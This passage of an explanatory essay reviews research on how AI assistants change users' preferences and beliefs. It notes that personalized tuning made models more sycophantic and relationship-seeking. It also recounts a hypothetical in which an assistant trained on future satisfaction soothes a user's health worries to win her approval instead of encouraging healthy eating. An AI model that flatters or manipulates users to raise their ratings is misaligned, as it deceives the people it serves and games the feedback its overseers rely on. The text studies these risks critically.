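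Participants in all three groups did become more accepting of people who seek friendship from chatbots or tell them intimate things. Akbulut and colleagues attribute such changes to repeated exposure, but the study had no group without a chatbot to help confirm this. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, memory also made no difference to how appealing people found the chatbot.

Training on individual preferences has also had modest effects. In *PRISM-X*, people rated a model tuned to their own past ratings only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one tuned to everybody's. Both kinds of tuning made the model more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking. These trials lasted days or weeks, or tested small models, so they don't rule out larger effects from an assistant that someone has used for years.

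Assistants can also give reasons. A recommender can make someone keener on tennis by showing them more of it, but it doesn't usually argue for tennis. If an assistant changes a user's mind with a sound argument, the user may be glad, and a developer who tried to prevent all influence would prevent that change too. In an experiment that Qiu and colleagues cite, conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, the opposite of what happened to Bob. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a study in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice if it was badly justified.

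Later approval isn't enough to show that a change was welcome. Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, by imagining that the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and Alice ends up content with her diet and with the assistant. She might give the assistant the same rating if it had instead shown her that her worries rested on a misread test result. To distinguish these cases, a developer would have to check whether what the assistant told her was true, and whether she would still approve if she knew how it had changed her mind.
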